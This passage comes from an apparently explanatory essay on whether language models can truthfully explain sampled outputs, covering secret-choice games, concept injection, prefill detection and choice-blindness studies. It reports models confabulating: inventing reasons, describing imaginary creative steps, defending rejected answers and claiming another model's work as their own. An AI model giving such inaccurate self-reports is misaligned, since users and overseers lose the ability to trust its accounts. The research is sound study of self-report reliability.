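Server load can be recovered too. Cankaya found that runs with the same type of GPU, software and batch size gave results identical to the last bit, except in a few kernels that add numbers in an unpredictable order. A company would have to record only one extra number, the batch size, for each pass through the network. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, so an outsider could check the result without the same hardware. The work was meant to let inspectors verify what a company's computers had run,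 but the same records could show whether a different load would have made the model give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens".

In this respect both cases resemble that of P.S., whose experimenters knew that a snow scene had led his left hand to pick the shovel. The snow scene also made sense of his choice, but knowing that a server was handling nine requests instead of eight does not help anyone understand why a biography should mention New York City.

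The watermark numbers are also unrelated to the subject of the question. They depend on the key, the candidate and the last few tokens, so "No" gets the same number after the same four tokens whether the question was about a prime number or a medicine. The company uses the key so that it can recognise its model's text. That explains the pattern across hundreds of tokens, but not why this answer was "No", because a different key could have produced "Yes" and served the same purpose equally well.

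The network also has no counterpart to P.S.'s right hemisphere, which held the missing explanation. The watermark key is outside the network. The effects of rounding are inside it, but they are small arithmetic errors, not an unreported view about Feynman.

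## A secret number that was never chosen

A user can also ask a model about a choice that never appeared in the conversation. Suppose the user tells it to pick a number secretly, plays a few rounds of a guessing game, and then asks which number it picked and why. The model will usually name a number and give a reason, but it had not picked one unless it wrote the number down where the user couldn't see it.

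### Ten options and the word "DONE"

Shkolnikov ran this game on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the models from his equipment-log experiment. He showed them ten two-digit numbers, labelled 0 to 9, and told them to choose one without revealing it and reply only with "DONE".

If 1,000 runs reach this point, they all contain the same text, including the reply "DONE", which Shkolnikov's software wrote into the conversation. The network's internal state is therefore the same in every run, apart from tiny rounding differences. The secret option can't be 7 in one run and 3 in another, because no difference between the runs could account for it.

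The runs first differ when someone asks for the number and the software draws the answer. In a demonstration Shkolnikov describes, the experimenter plays every game at temperature zero until the final question, then raises the temperature for the answer alone. If the runs end in different numbers, the final draw must have produced the difference.

In the experiment, he asked the model "Which option did you choose?" and recorded the probability of each of the ten possible answers. He compared games in which the model had only been told to choose with games in which the text already contained a choice.

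| What the conversation contained | Answer when asked for the choice |
|---|---|
| Only the instruction to choose secretly | Spread over the ten options |
| A statement that the secret choice was option 8 | Option 8, with about 99.9% of the probability |
| A choice the software had drawn earlier and added to the text | The same option in about 99% of continuations |

When the text stated the choice and Shkolnikov asked for the two-digit number instead of its label, both models gave the right number in all 160 cases.

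Shkolnikov uses the term deferred commitment for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice existed earlier. People can make the same mistake with reasons, by taking a model's later explanation as evidence that it had that reason at the time.

A guessing game can hide the mistake, because the answers gradually narrow the options. In Shkolnikov's main version, the software supplied the answers to five yes/no questions, and two of those answers ruled out every option except 8. A model that then named option 8 could have deduced it from the conversation without having chosen it beforehand. He also ran a version in which the questions ruled out nothing.

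### Reasons for the choice

Shkolnikov then asked "Why did you choose that option?" and required a one-sentence answer that began "I chose index N because", with the number filled in. When the software had already drawn a choice and added it to the text, the models explained that choice. In a control, Shkolnikov told the models in the instructions that the secret choice was option 8 and that they had chosen it because it was even-numbered. The models repeated that reason. Shkolnikov doesn't say how often either result occurred.

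The control shows that a model can repeat a reason that is in its text, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can report a cause. Shkolnikov had selected option 8 himself and then written a reason that was true of it. The models repeated the text correctly, but the events it described never happened. The reason also wouldn't have singled out option 8, since half of the ten labels are even.

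The required opening also makes it hard for a model to say that it never chose. It could finish the sentence with "I picked at random", but it would still be claiming to have picked. Ordinary users also assume that the model chose when they ask "Why did you choose 3?"

If the software draws "3" only when the user asks for the number, an explanation could happen to match a reason for "3" computed at that moment. It would still be wrong about the timing, because it presents the reason as part of a decision made several turns earlier. P.S., by contrast, had already pointed at the shovel when he was asked why.

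### Checking whether there is a number

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) made this argument before these experiments, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, using the game of Twenty Questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones, so the set of objects it could still name shrinks with every question. *Demystifying the oracle* compares this to a "surprise" version of the game described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which there is no object at the start and the answers gradually determine one.

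Shanahan and colleagues proposed a check that anyone with a "regenerate" button can do. The user asks the chatbot to reveal its object, then regenerates the reply. Sometimes the chatbot will name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start.

A numerical version of this check comes from Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. An honest player who has thought of a number says "Yes" to exactly one of the ten questions. Over many games, the probabilities of a "Yes" must therefore satisfy

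P(Yes to 1) + P(Yes to 2) + … + P(Yes to 10) = 1

Seven models said "No" every time, for a total of zero. "No" is probably right for any one number, but a model that had a number in mind and answered honestly would have said "Yes" to it. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to the right total of 1, with 1.085. But its total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. A model that said "Yes" at random one time in ten would also pass the original test, so the right total doesn't show that the model had chosen a number.

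Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o reached the end without contradicting itself in only 13.5 percent of games. They attribute the contradictions mainly to the lack of a fixed object. But when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings by properties such as size and weight, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5 percent of games. The lack of a fixed object can therefore explain only some of the contradictions.

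### Drifting beliefs, or no belief to drift

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, interpreted similar behaviour as a change of mind. They gave a model ten numbers, told it to choose one secretly and had a second model try to guess it. After each turn they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had chosen. The main game didn't include this question, so the answer couldn't influence later turns.

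GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 percent of turns in this game and on 23 percent in a version with named things instead of numbers. Its visible answers never contradicted one another in either version. Luo and colleagues ran the answering models at temperature zero wherever the companies' software allowed it, so random draws are unlikely to explain the changes in GPT-4o's answers. They concluded that the models' internal goals had drifted in a way the other player could not notice.

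This interpretation has some merit. Luo and colleagues define a belief as a probability distribution over the ten options, and the network does produce such a distribution whenever someone asks. At temperature zero, the model gives the most probable option, so the conversation so far determines its answer. If that answer is 3 early in the game and 7 later, the model's leaning has changed. That is a problem for anyone who wants a chatbot to play a consistent character, whatever the change is called.

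Their account also assumes that the model selected a target at the start and then moved away from it. Shkolnikov objects that the question about the target adds new text, so the answer reflects the network's probabilities after that addition rather than any target it may have selected earlier. When he repeated the procedure without stating a choice in the text, the answers changed much as Luo and colleagues had found, but the changes almost disappeared when he stated one. Luo and colleagues likewise report that the models stay consistent when the conversation contains the target.

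Both groups therefore agree that the question reliably recovers a choice when one exists. Shkolnikov's interpretation fits this better, since a model that had chosen 3 should have been able to say so a turn later. Luo and colleagues also told the models to ignore all other instructions when they saw the question, and Shkolnikov found that such wording changed the answers mainly when the text contained no choice.

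A training experiment by Luo and colleagues also fits the idea that there was no single secret number. They trained Qwen 2.5 14B to keep its probabilities close to those it gave when first asked. Its answer about the target then changed on 14 percent of turns instead of 37 percent, but its yes/no answers still contradicted one another in every game. With a different training method, the answer about the target still changed on 32 percent of turns, but the share of games with contradictions fell to 14 percent. If both kinds of answer had depended on one secret number, they should have improved together.

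### Hangman without a word

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and shows only how many letters it has. The other player guesses letters, and the host fills in the correct ones. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that a model seeing only the public conversation can't both keep a word secret and play consistently with it.

Suppose the board shows six blanks, and the secret word could be "planet" or "puzzle". The player asks for an A. The correct answer is yes for "planet" and no for "puzzle". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model has the same probability of saying yes in both. It can't be right every time for both words, and adding randomness doesn't help.

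The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A model that used "planet" in every game could play consistently using only the conversation, and a player who didn't know its habit couldn't work out the word from the blanks. The proof and Shkolnikov's argument both rule out only a secret that varies from game to game.

Baldelli and colleagues then tested four models. After four turns, they copied the conversation, asked one copy to reveal the word, and asked other copies about five candidates that fitted the board, including the revealed word. To pass, a model had to say yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. The table gives the pass rates over 50 games per model.

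| Model | Public conversation only | Earlier hidden reasoning kept | Private notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

The private notes were a short block of text that the player couldn't see. After each turn, a separate step rewrote them for the next. They worked nearly as well as the full reasoning or better, except with the smallest model, and took up about a tenth of the space. Existing memory systems for chatbots hardly helped, because they stored what had been said in public, such as that the player wanted to guess the letter H, and not the secret word.

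Memory didn't fully solve the problem in a second task, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis. Even with private notes, Qwen3 32B passed only 18 percent of the time and had a strong tendency to give the illness away. Without notes, no model passed more than 26 percent of the time, and a student could ask sensible questions for the whole session without learning that the patient had no particular illness.

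### The model that admitted it had no word

Baldelli and colleagues also played Hangman with three commercial chatbots in November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, said it was thinking of a word, drew five blanks and told the player the word had no A. The researchers then asked it to be completely honest about whether the word was written anywhere in the conversation. It replied that it had no word and that its claim to be thinking of one had been "role-play". Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made similar admissions.

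These admissions were correct, but each model had been asked to admit that it didn't have the word if it couldn't see the word in the conversation. None of the three had raised the problem when asked about the letter A, which was when it first mattered.

Gemini's case is more complicated, because it did choose a word in the first turn but had lost it by the second. Its interface showed a summary of its hidden reasoning. According to the summary, Gemini decided on "GALAXY" in the first turn. When the player asked whether the word had an A, the summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered that there was no A.

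When challenged, Gemini said it had been looking for any word that fitted the board, without checking against a specific one. A model can play this way without a secret word, but according to the summary, Gemini had checked the letter against "JUNGLE" a moment earlier. If the summary is accurate, Gemini was wrong about how it had reached its answer, though it was right that it no longer had a word.

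### What a private scratchpad changes

Shanahan and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that a model could solve the problem by recording the object in a hidden monologue. Once the hidden reasoning contains a number, two runs can end in the same visible "DONE" and still hold different choices, because the network computes its state from the hidden text too. Shkolnikov's argument then no longer applies. But the choice lasts only as long as the software keeps giving the model that text.

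Companies and models differ in whether they keep the reasoning from earlier turns. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and earlier models lost it, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 and all models numbered 4.6 or higher keep it. In an example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the visible text carries over from step to step but the reasoning is discarded. Baldelli and colleagues' results for the public conversation therefore don't apply to every current chatbot.

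Even with newer models, a secret can be temporarily unavailable. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude Opus 5.5 can't read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable picked a Hangman word and an app switched to Opus for one turn, Opus would have to answer without the word. Fable could read the word again when the app switched back, but the board might no longer match it. Current models also determine how much they reason, and one that replied "DONE" without reasoning first would have written no number down.

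A later success doesn't always show that a model kept an earlier choice. Huang and colleagues asked models to think of four numbers and follow a magic trick that moves and removes numbers until the last one left should match one set aside earlier. Most models without hidden reasoning almost never produced a match, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, produced one in all 150 trials. But the researchers asked for both numbers only at the end, so a model could have made up four numbers at that point and worked through the whole trick then.

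Hidden reasoning doesn't remove the random draw either. If it contains "I'll pick 7", the software drew the "7" there instead of in the visible reply. The model can later report truthfully that it chose 7, but explaining why it chose 7 and not 4 is as difficult as before. If the reasoning weighed the options before settling on 7, those considerations were in the text when the network scored "7", so they may well have influenced the choice. A user would find this hard to check. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, users see at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, written by a different model.

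### A favourite shared by every run

The identical state after "DONE" may still strongly favour one option. In the number game, GPT-4o answered "Yes" mostly to 7, and GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" more often than any other Hangman word. Such a preference has a cause inside the network, so a model that explained "7" by saying that the number often comes to mind could be partly right.

If a model favoured one answer strongly enough, every run would give it, and nobody could tell from the answers whether the model had chosen at the start or only when asked. Shanahan's regenerate test wouldn't help either, because each new reply would name the same object. It might even be reasonable to say that the model had a secret number if the number was the same in every run. But Gemma and Qwen spread their answers over the ten options, and GPT-OSS 120B, which tended to pick "planet", still failed 88 percent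 of its Hangman games without private memory.

To show that a model has settled on something before it answers, researchers need to find the choice in the network's activations. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) did this for models that had to answer from one of two documents that disagreed. In a Qwen model, a measurement of the activations scored 0.994 at distinguishing the two choices on new examples, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It still tracked the chosen document when the researchers swapped the documents' order.

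The choice was clear only when the model was about to give its answer. Measurements at the end of the question and at the start of the reply were much weaker. Researchers could use the same method to look for a leaning towards 7 after "DONE", but they would find the same leaning in every run, including those in which the model later answered 3.

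## A word the model did not choose: what it can tell afterwards

Just before a word appears, the network scores every candidate, and the software usually keeps part of that calculation. By contrast, a model asked for a secret number it never picked has nothing to report. If a model could consult the saved calculation, it might answer a question about an odd word by saying that it hadn't been about to write it. That answer could be true and wouldn't require an invented reason. Researchers have tested this with prefills, which are pieces of text that someone else places in the model's turn.

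### "Did you mean to say that?"

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He gave Claude models a sentence, for example about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and told them to say immediately what word it brought to mind. He then filled in a random word as the model's answer. In the next turn he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" He used 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and a separate model judged whether each reply disowned the word.

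The models usually said, correctly, that the word was an accident. They could have reached this answer by rereading the sentence and working out afresh that "bread" was an unlikely response to it, or by drawing on what they had computed before "bread" appeared.

To find out which, Lindsey changed the earlier activations without changing the text. He recorded the network's activations when someone asked it to talk about bread, then subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. The difference is a pattern that roughly represents bread. Adding such a pattern to the activations is called concept injection.

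Injecting the pattern for the forced word while the network was processing the sentence made Claude Opus 4.1 disown the word less often. Injecting the pattern for some other random word had less effect, as did injecting the right pattern after the forced word, during the follow-up question. Whether the model disowned the word therefore depended partly on activations from before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many of the other Claude models. In Opus 4.1, it appeared only with injections slightly past the middle of the network.

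After accepting the word, the model explained why it had come to mind. Lindsey shows two such explanations. The model stated one, which was plausible, with confidence. The other, for "bread", was so strange that the model backed away from it.

This case resembles that of P.S., since in both an experimenter had planted something that the explanation left out. But P.S. really had chosen the shovel, whereas the software would have written "bread" even without the injected pattern. The pattern only led the model to say it had chosen the word, so both that claim and the reason it then gave were false.

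When asked about a word it had not chosen, Claude usually gave no reason for it. This still counts against the idea that a model must always invent a reason.

### How well models detect a planted concept

Lindsey's result suggests that a model can make some use of its earlier activations. In a more direct test, he told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one and, if so, what it was about. He counted a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, he injected the concept of oceans, and the model denied noticing anything but then remarked that the ocean was calm.

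Detection rates can vary widely between concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The model detected them 38 percent of the time on average, but it never detected 63 of them and detected another 55 at least 90 percent of the time.

A model's denial is also weak evidence that its network holds no trace of an injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while it processed an earlier turn, and removed it before asking the model about it. The probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent with an injection and 0.2 percent without. When they added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9 percent with an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without.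 When they converted the activations a few layers before the output into word probabilities, "yes" came close to 100 percent after an injection, but the last layers weakened it.

These results depend heavily on wording. The same document lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75 to 38 percent. Injections also shifted the Qwen model's answers to some confusing questions unrelated to introspection, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. That is smaller than the largest shift on the introspective question, but still substantial.

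Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect injections and ask what the detection consists of. The network might represent its own state, or it might just be sensitive to something irregular, which the model then reports. They also discuss Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's finding that models notice something is wrong but often can't identify the concept and fall back on common words. When a model is asked about an odd word, sensitivity to irregularity would support the answer "that word was unlikely", but not an account of where the word came from.

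Models can even detect noise if it enters the network. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the activations for one sentence and asked eight models which sentence had been disturbed. All eight could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. The random number in an ordinary draw never enters the network, so it leaves no such disturbance to detect.

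An injected concept can also lead a model to invent events in the conversation. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a small reasoning model that had to write a haiku about a quark while researchers injected the concept of antibiotics. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected this to antibiotics, which the user had not done. The cause was inside the network, as the snow scene was inside P.S.'s brain, but the model gave a different cause that fitted what it was about to write.

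### How the network registers surprise

The surprisal of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in units called nats. A certain token has a surprisal of zero, and less likely tokens have higher surprisal. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could be drawn.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that a model's next-token predictions are less uncertain when the model wrote the preceding text. They gave Llama 3.1 70B answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by Llama itself and some by four other models, and measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities. The entropy was lowest on its own answers. Each of the other four models also had its lowest entropy on its own text when tested the same way. The version of Llama without chat training showed almost no difference. Models with about 2 billion parameters showed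 no clear difference, while models with about 70 billion had entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own text.

One likely contributor is a pattern in the activations that tracks how surprising the latest token was. G. and Lindsey showed that Llama uses this information. When they pushed its activations towards the pattern for a more surprising token, the entropy of the next prediction rose, and it fell when they pushed them towards the pattern for a less surprising one.

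They also measured the effect of single tokens. They kept the text fixed, appended one token from the model's own distribution, and compared the entropy before (H) with the entropy after (H′). If S is the surprisal of the appended token, the change was roughly

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

The fraction on the right measures how much more surprising the token was than an average draw from the same distribution. The sensitivity a was similar in chats and in web text. The constant β was close to zero for web text but strongly negative in chats, where entropy tended to fall even after a token of average surprise.

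This test comes closest to an ordinary draw, because sampling software could have picked any of the appended tokens. In the Yes/No example, the entropy is 0.50 nats. The fraction is about 2.3 for a drawn "No", which has a surprisal of 1.62, and about −0.56 for a "Yes", which has a surprisal of 0.22. If the same relation holds in this example, the network's prediction of the next token will be less certain after a "No" than after a "Yes". The network's later calculations would then carry a trace of the unlikely draw, even though the text contains only the word.

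In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open-weight models answer simple factual questions and replaced every "the" with an unrelated word as soon as the model produced it. The model then had to continue from the altered text. For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a replacement was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in an undisturbed answer. But fewer than one reply in 1,000 stated that a word had been substituted.

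Depending on the model, between 1 and 46 percent of replies did remark that a word was out of place. The explanations they gave were often false:

- Qwen2.5 72B, after "rowboat" appeared in its answer about the days of the week, said that it had meant to write "That's all!" and apologised for its mistake.
- Qwen2.5 14B treated "doormat" as a typing error in the user's question.
- Gemma 3 27B said it had put in "scarf" to be playful.

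The models whose surprisal rose most were not the ones that commented most often on the odd word. Surprisal rose most in gpt-oss-20B, which commented on the word in 13 percent of replies. Qwen2.5 14B did so in 46 percent, although its surprisal rose only a third as much.

However, the method made it difficult for the models to report accurately. The software kept replacing "the" inside their comments, so a model that tried to name the missing word produced the odd one again. One model wrote that "Lantern is replaced with lantern". Most replies also became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. The very low rate of correct reports therefore probably understates what these models could say about a single altered word in an otherwise normal answer. The apologies and jokes are stronger evidence, because the method did not force the models to give a false cause.

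### Comparing the answer with a plan

When someone asks a chat model to think of a food and say why it is interesting, the choice of food is often fixed before the model writes anything. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each of eight such open requests. The answers covered far fewer topics than those of the same model without chat training. The researchers also began answers with prefills such as "Haggis is". The rest of the answer had higher entropy when the prefill followed the open request than when it followed a request to describe haggis. A prefill on another topic seems to conflict with a plan the network has already formed.

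They next asked Llama 3.1 70B to answer a request and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. To test whether the report relied on the stored plan, they replaced the stored results for the user's request (numbers called keys and values) with those from a matching request, leaving the visible text unchanged.

In five topics where Llama had correctly detected a prefill, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When the researchers swapped in the numbers from a request for the prefilled topic, the probability fell below 0.01 in four cases and to 0.16 in the fifth. When Llama had freely chosen its topic, swapping in numbers from a request for a different topic could make it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight topics for at least one timing of the swap.

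The swap changed the verdict even when the researchers made it after Llama had finished its answer, just before the assessment began. Llama therefore seems to compare the answer with the plan only when it has to give a verdict, not while it is writing.

At least in this test, Llama's verdict depended on a different mechanism from the one through which surprise affects the entropy of its predictions. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the swap into the part that lay along the patterns for surprise and entropy and the part that did not. The first part left the verdict unchanged, while the second changed it as much as the full swap did.

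The evidence for a stored plan comes from one model and eight simple requests. If the finding applies more widely, a model could mistake its own unlikely draw for a prefill. Suppose it plans to write about pizza, and the draw decides between "Pizza is" and "One food I like is pizza". Both openings fit the plan, so comparing them with it would show no mismatch. But if an unlikely draw began the answer with "Haggis", the same comparison might lead the model to report a prefill.

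### Recognising a turn from another source

Whole passages offer more evidence than a single word. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 stored conversations with text from another model. They then asked 14 models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the turn came from a different source than the others.

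They scored the ratings with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen replaced turn as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original. Guessing scores 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.80, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.66. Three older GPT models scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate the original turns as more suspicious.

This test measures whether a model can detect that one turn doesn't match the rest. The original turns came from public collections of conversations, so the tested models hadn't written those either. A model could do well by detecting a change of style, without any access to its own earlier states.

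When the researchers told the models to continue and didn't ask about tampering, each model mentioned it in fewer than 1 percent of cases. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers had inserted an irrelevant passage about LangChain, a programming tool. When asked about tampering, Claude Sonnet 4 rated its probability at 100, but when told to continue, it carried on with the original subject and didn't mention the passage.

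Wang and colleagues also tested models on minor preferences that they expressed consistently, such as independent games over blockbusters, so that the researchers knew what each model would normally say. They then inserted text in the model's turn that argued for the opposite. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that it had written. Detection of tampered reasoning rose to 95 percent with the most helpful instructions they tried. In about a quarter of the cases where the insertion was in its reasoning or an earlier turn, Opus returned to its usual preference but still said that all the text was its own.

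Longer transcripts of coding work showed that the cues can mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and claimed it as its own, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." Several models were more likely to claim work that had succeeded. In another transcript, Opus 4.5 correctly said it had not written a message, but one reason it gave was a hidden formatting tag that the researchers' software had left there by accident. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, likewise found that models' verdicts on prefilled replies changed with the wording of the question. A token drawn in the ordinary way comes with no stray tag and usually no change of style, so most of these cues would be missing.

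### Defending the answer it rejected

In choice blindness experiments, the model does make a choice, but the experimenter then tells it that it chose the other option. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 15 models compare two chatbot responses, say which was better and explain why. In the next turn, Wu congratulated the model on preferring the response it had rejected and asked what made that response stronger.

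Nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 percent. People miss such switches far more often, as the experiment with photographs of faces showed, but they usually can't reread a record of their choice. Each model's choice and reasons were still in the conversation, so it could catch the error by reading them.

Wu therefore repeated the test without the reasons, so the model's first answer was only the label of its choice. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false statements rose from 1.5 percent to 51.7 percent, although the conversation still showed which label it had given. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models, while six caught nearly every false statement in both versions.

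In one pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 accepted a false statement about which response it had preferred. It had chosen response B and called A unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it said that A addressed the user's request directly and that B brought in a confusing tangent. This was the only failure in 100 pilot trials, and the model's original preference had been weak. In the main experiment, too, the models accepted false statements more readily when their preference was weak.

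Weak preferences are also the easiest for a random draw to overturn. If a network gives B a probability of 0.55 and A 0.45, it has computed almost as much support for the rejected response, A, as for the chosen one, B. A defence of A might accurately describe some of that support, but it would be wrong to present it as the reason for a choice the model had not made. A defence of B would also be wrong if it claimed to explain why B was chosen over A.

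Pressure changed the models' answers more than false statements did. When Wu correctly stated their choice but pushed them to reconsider, the median model switched 91 percent of the time. Several of these models had reliably corrected him when he calmly misstated their choice, so they switched even though they could identify it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* showed that, without such pressure, models tend to keep an answer they take to be their own. A user who asks "Why did you say no?" presents the word as the model's own.

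### What an ordinary draw leaves behind

Lindsey's forced words were mostly very unlikely because he had paired them with sentences at random. Words that the software draws are usually much more likely. If a forced word had a probability of 0.001, for example, the software would draw it only about once in a thousand draws.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal in nats |
|---|---|---|
| A forced word such as "bread" | 0.001 | 6.9 |
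| "students" after "The study found that" | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| The wrong "No" | 0.198 | 1.6 |
| The right "Yes" | 0.802 | 0.2 |

If models disown a word because it was very unlikely, they will probably accept most words chosen by ordinary sampling. A "No" that had a one in five chance is a normal output, so a model asked whether it meant the word would have little reason to call it an accident. This is an inference, because these experiments did not ask models about words sampled in the ordinary way.

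By the measure that G. and Lindsey used, the word "students" may be less surprising than expected, even though the network ranked "participants" higher and "students" was chosen only by chance. In that example, the four leading candidates together had 22 percent of the probability. If the other 78 percent were spread evenly over 2,000 tokens, the entropy would be about 6.7 nats, and an average draw would be nearly twice as surprising as "students".

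Sampling sometimes selects a token as unlikely as a forced word. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that was writing coherently when the software drew a random Tibetan token. In cases like this, the most likely token was a sensible continuation, most often "the", but the probability was spread over many tokens and the draw selected an unlikely one.

A model might well disown the Tibetan token if asked about it, but it could not tell whether the random draw had produced the token or an experimenter had inserted it. The text is the same in both cases, so the model would be equally likely to answer "That was an accident" in either one. Also, if an experimenter forced the word that the network had ranked highest, the model would have no basis for disowning it.

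The forced-word experiments therefore show that some models can tell whether a word fitted what the network had computed, which is a separate fact from where the word came from. "I wasn't about to say that" could be a true answer about the Tibetan token, even without knowledge of the random number. "Someone must have inserted it" would be an invented cause, although the same sentence would have been correct about "bread".

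## A model asked to report its own temperature

A model that can't tell how the draw picked one word might still be able to tell how random its writing is in general. Temperature controls this randomness and normally stays the same for a whole reply, so the model has many words to judge it by. In 2025, two groups of researchers asked models to report their own temperature and disagreed about whether a correct report would count as introspection.

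### What the network has to go on

The software applies the temperature only after the network has computed its logits, so the network's internal state at the first token of a reply is the same at a temperature of 0.5 as at 1.5. After that, the temperature can affect the network's calculations only through the tokens already drawn.

Testing a model with a one-word question can be misleading. Suppose a user asks whether the temperature is high or low, and the network gives "LOW" a logit one point above "HIGH". The software then writes "HIGH" 12 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 34 percent of the time at 1.5, because a higher temperature makes the less likely word more probable. Over equal numbers of runs at the two settings, 61 percent of the answers are correct, although the network had no information about the temperature. If "HIGH" had led by one point instead, only 39 percent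 would be correct.

### An elephant poem

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) first asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision. It said it had jotted down words, pictured the elephants on the savanna and "read the poem aloud several times".

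Gemini could not have read anything aloud. It also had no draft to revise, because this version did not write out any reasoning before it answered. Comșa and Shanahan concluded that the account most likely imitated how human writers describe their work, but they allowed that parts could loosely fit what happened. For example, Gemini said it had chosen a simple rhyme scheme, and the rhyme in its first two lines did influence the lines that followed.

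Two more poems in their appendix open with the same two lines, apart from the spelling of "grey". This suggests that the network gave that opening a high probability and chance had little to do with it. In one of the accompanying accounts, Gemini says it considered alternatives to "gentle giants" before keeping the phrase. The network does score alternatives to every token, but there is no sign that the account drew on those scores. Evidently, a model can invent a story about how it chose its words even when chance played little part in the choice.

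### High or low

Human writers have no sampling temperature, so a model can't report its own by copying what people say about themselves. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0, an older model whose writing varied more with the setting, about its temperature. They used 0.5 as the low temperature and 1.5 as the high one.

When asked to estimate its temperature, Gemini usually denied having one, and sometimes answered as if the question were about body heat. When told that it had one, it correctly answered at the low setting that its temperature was relatively low, but at the high setting it rambled without reaching a verdict. It did better when asked to write a sentence about elephants, reflect on that sentence and finish with "HIGH" or "LOW". At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described the sentence as simple and factual, and answered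 "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains, pointed to the unconventional imagery, and answered "HIGH".

The appendix has ten more replies at the high setting, two of which wrongly end in "LOW". Comșa and Shanahan included those two to show that errors occur, so the ten replies don't give an accuracy rate. Some of the correct verdicts are also odd. In one, Gemini described its sentence as fairly unambiguous but judged its temperature to be high, although a plain sentence was usually its reason for answering low. The software samples the verdict at the high temperature too, so a correct verdict need not follow from the reasons before it.

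### A thermometer for the sleeper

Comșa and Shanahan count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and that state or mechanism helped cause the report. They call this definition lightweight because it doesn't require consciousness or direct access to one's own mind. The definition fits theories that say people understand themselves much as they understand others, by interpreting behavior. The account of the poem fails the test. The temperature reports pass when they are correct, because the temperature affects the style of the sentence and the model infers the temperature from that style.

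"Internal" here means hidden from the user. Temperature is internal to the whole system in this sense, but it is not part of the network's state.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) objected to the lightweight definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly, and their body temperature caused the reading that led to the answer. This meets the definition, but few people would call it introspection, since anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

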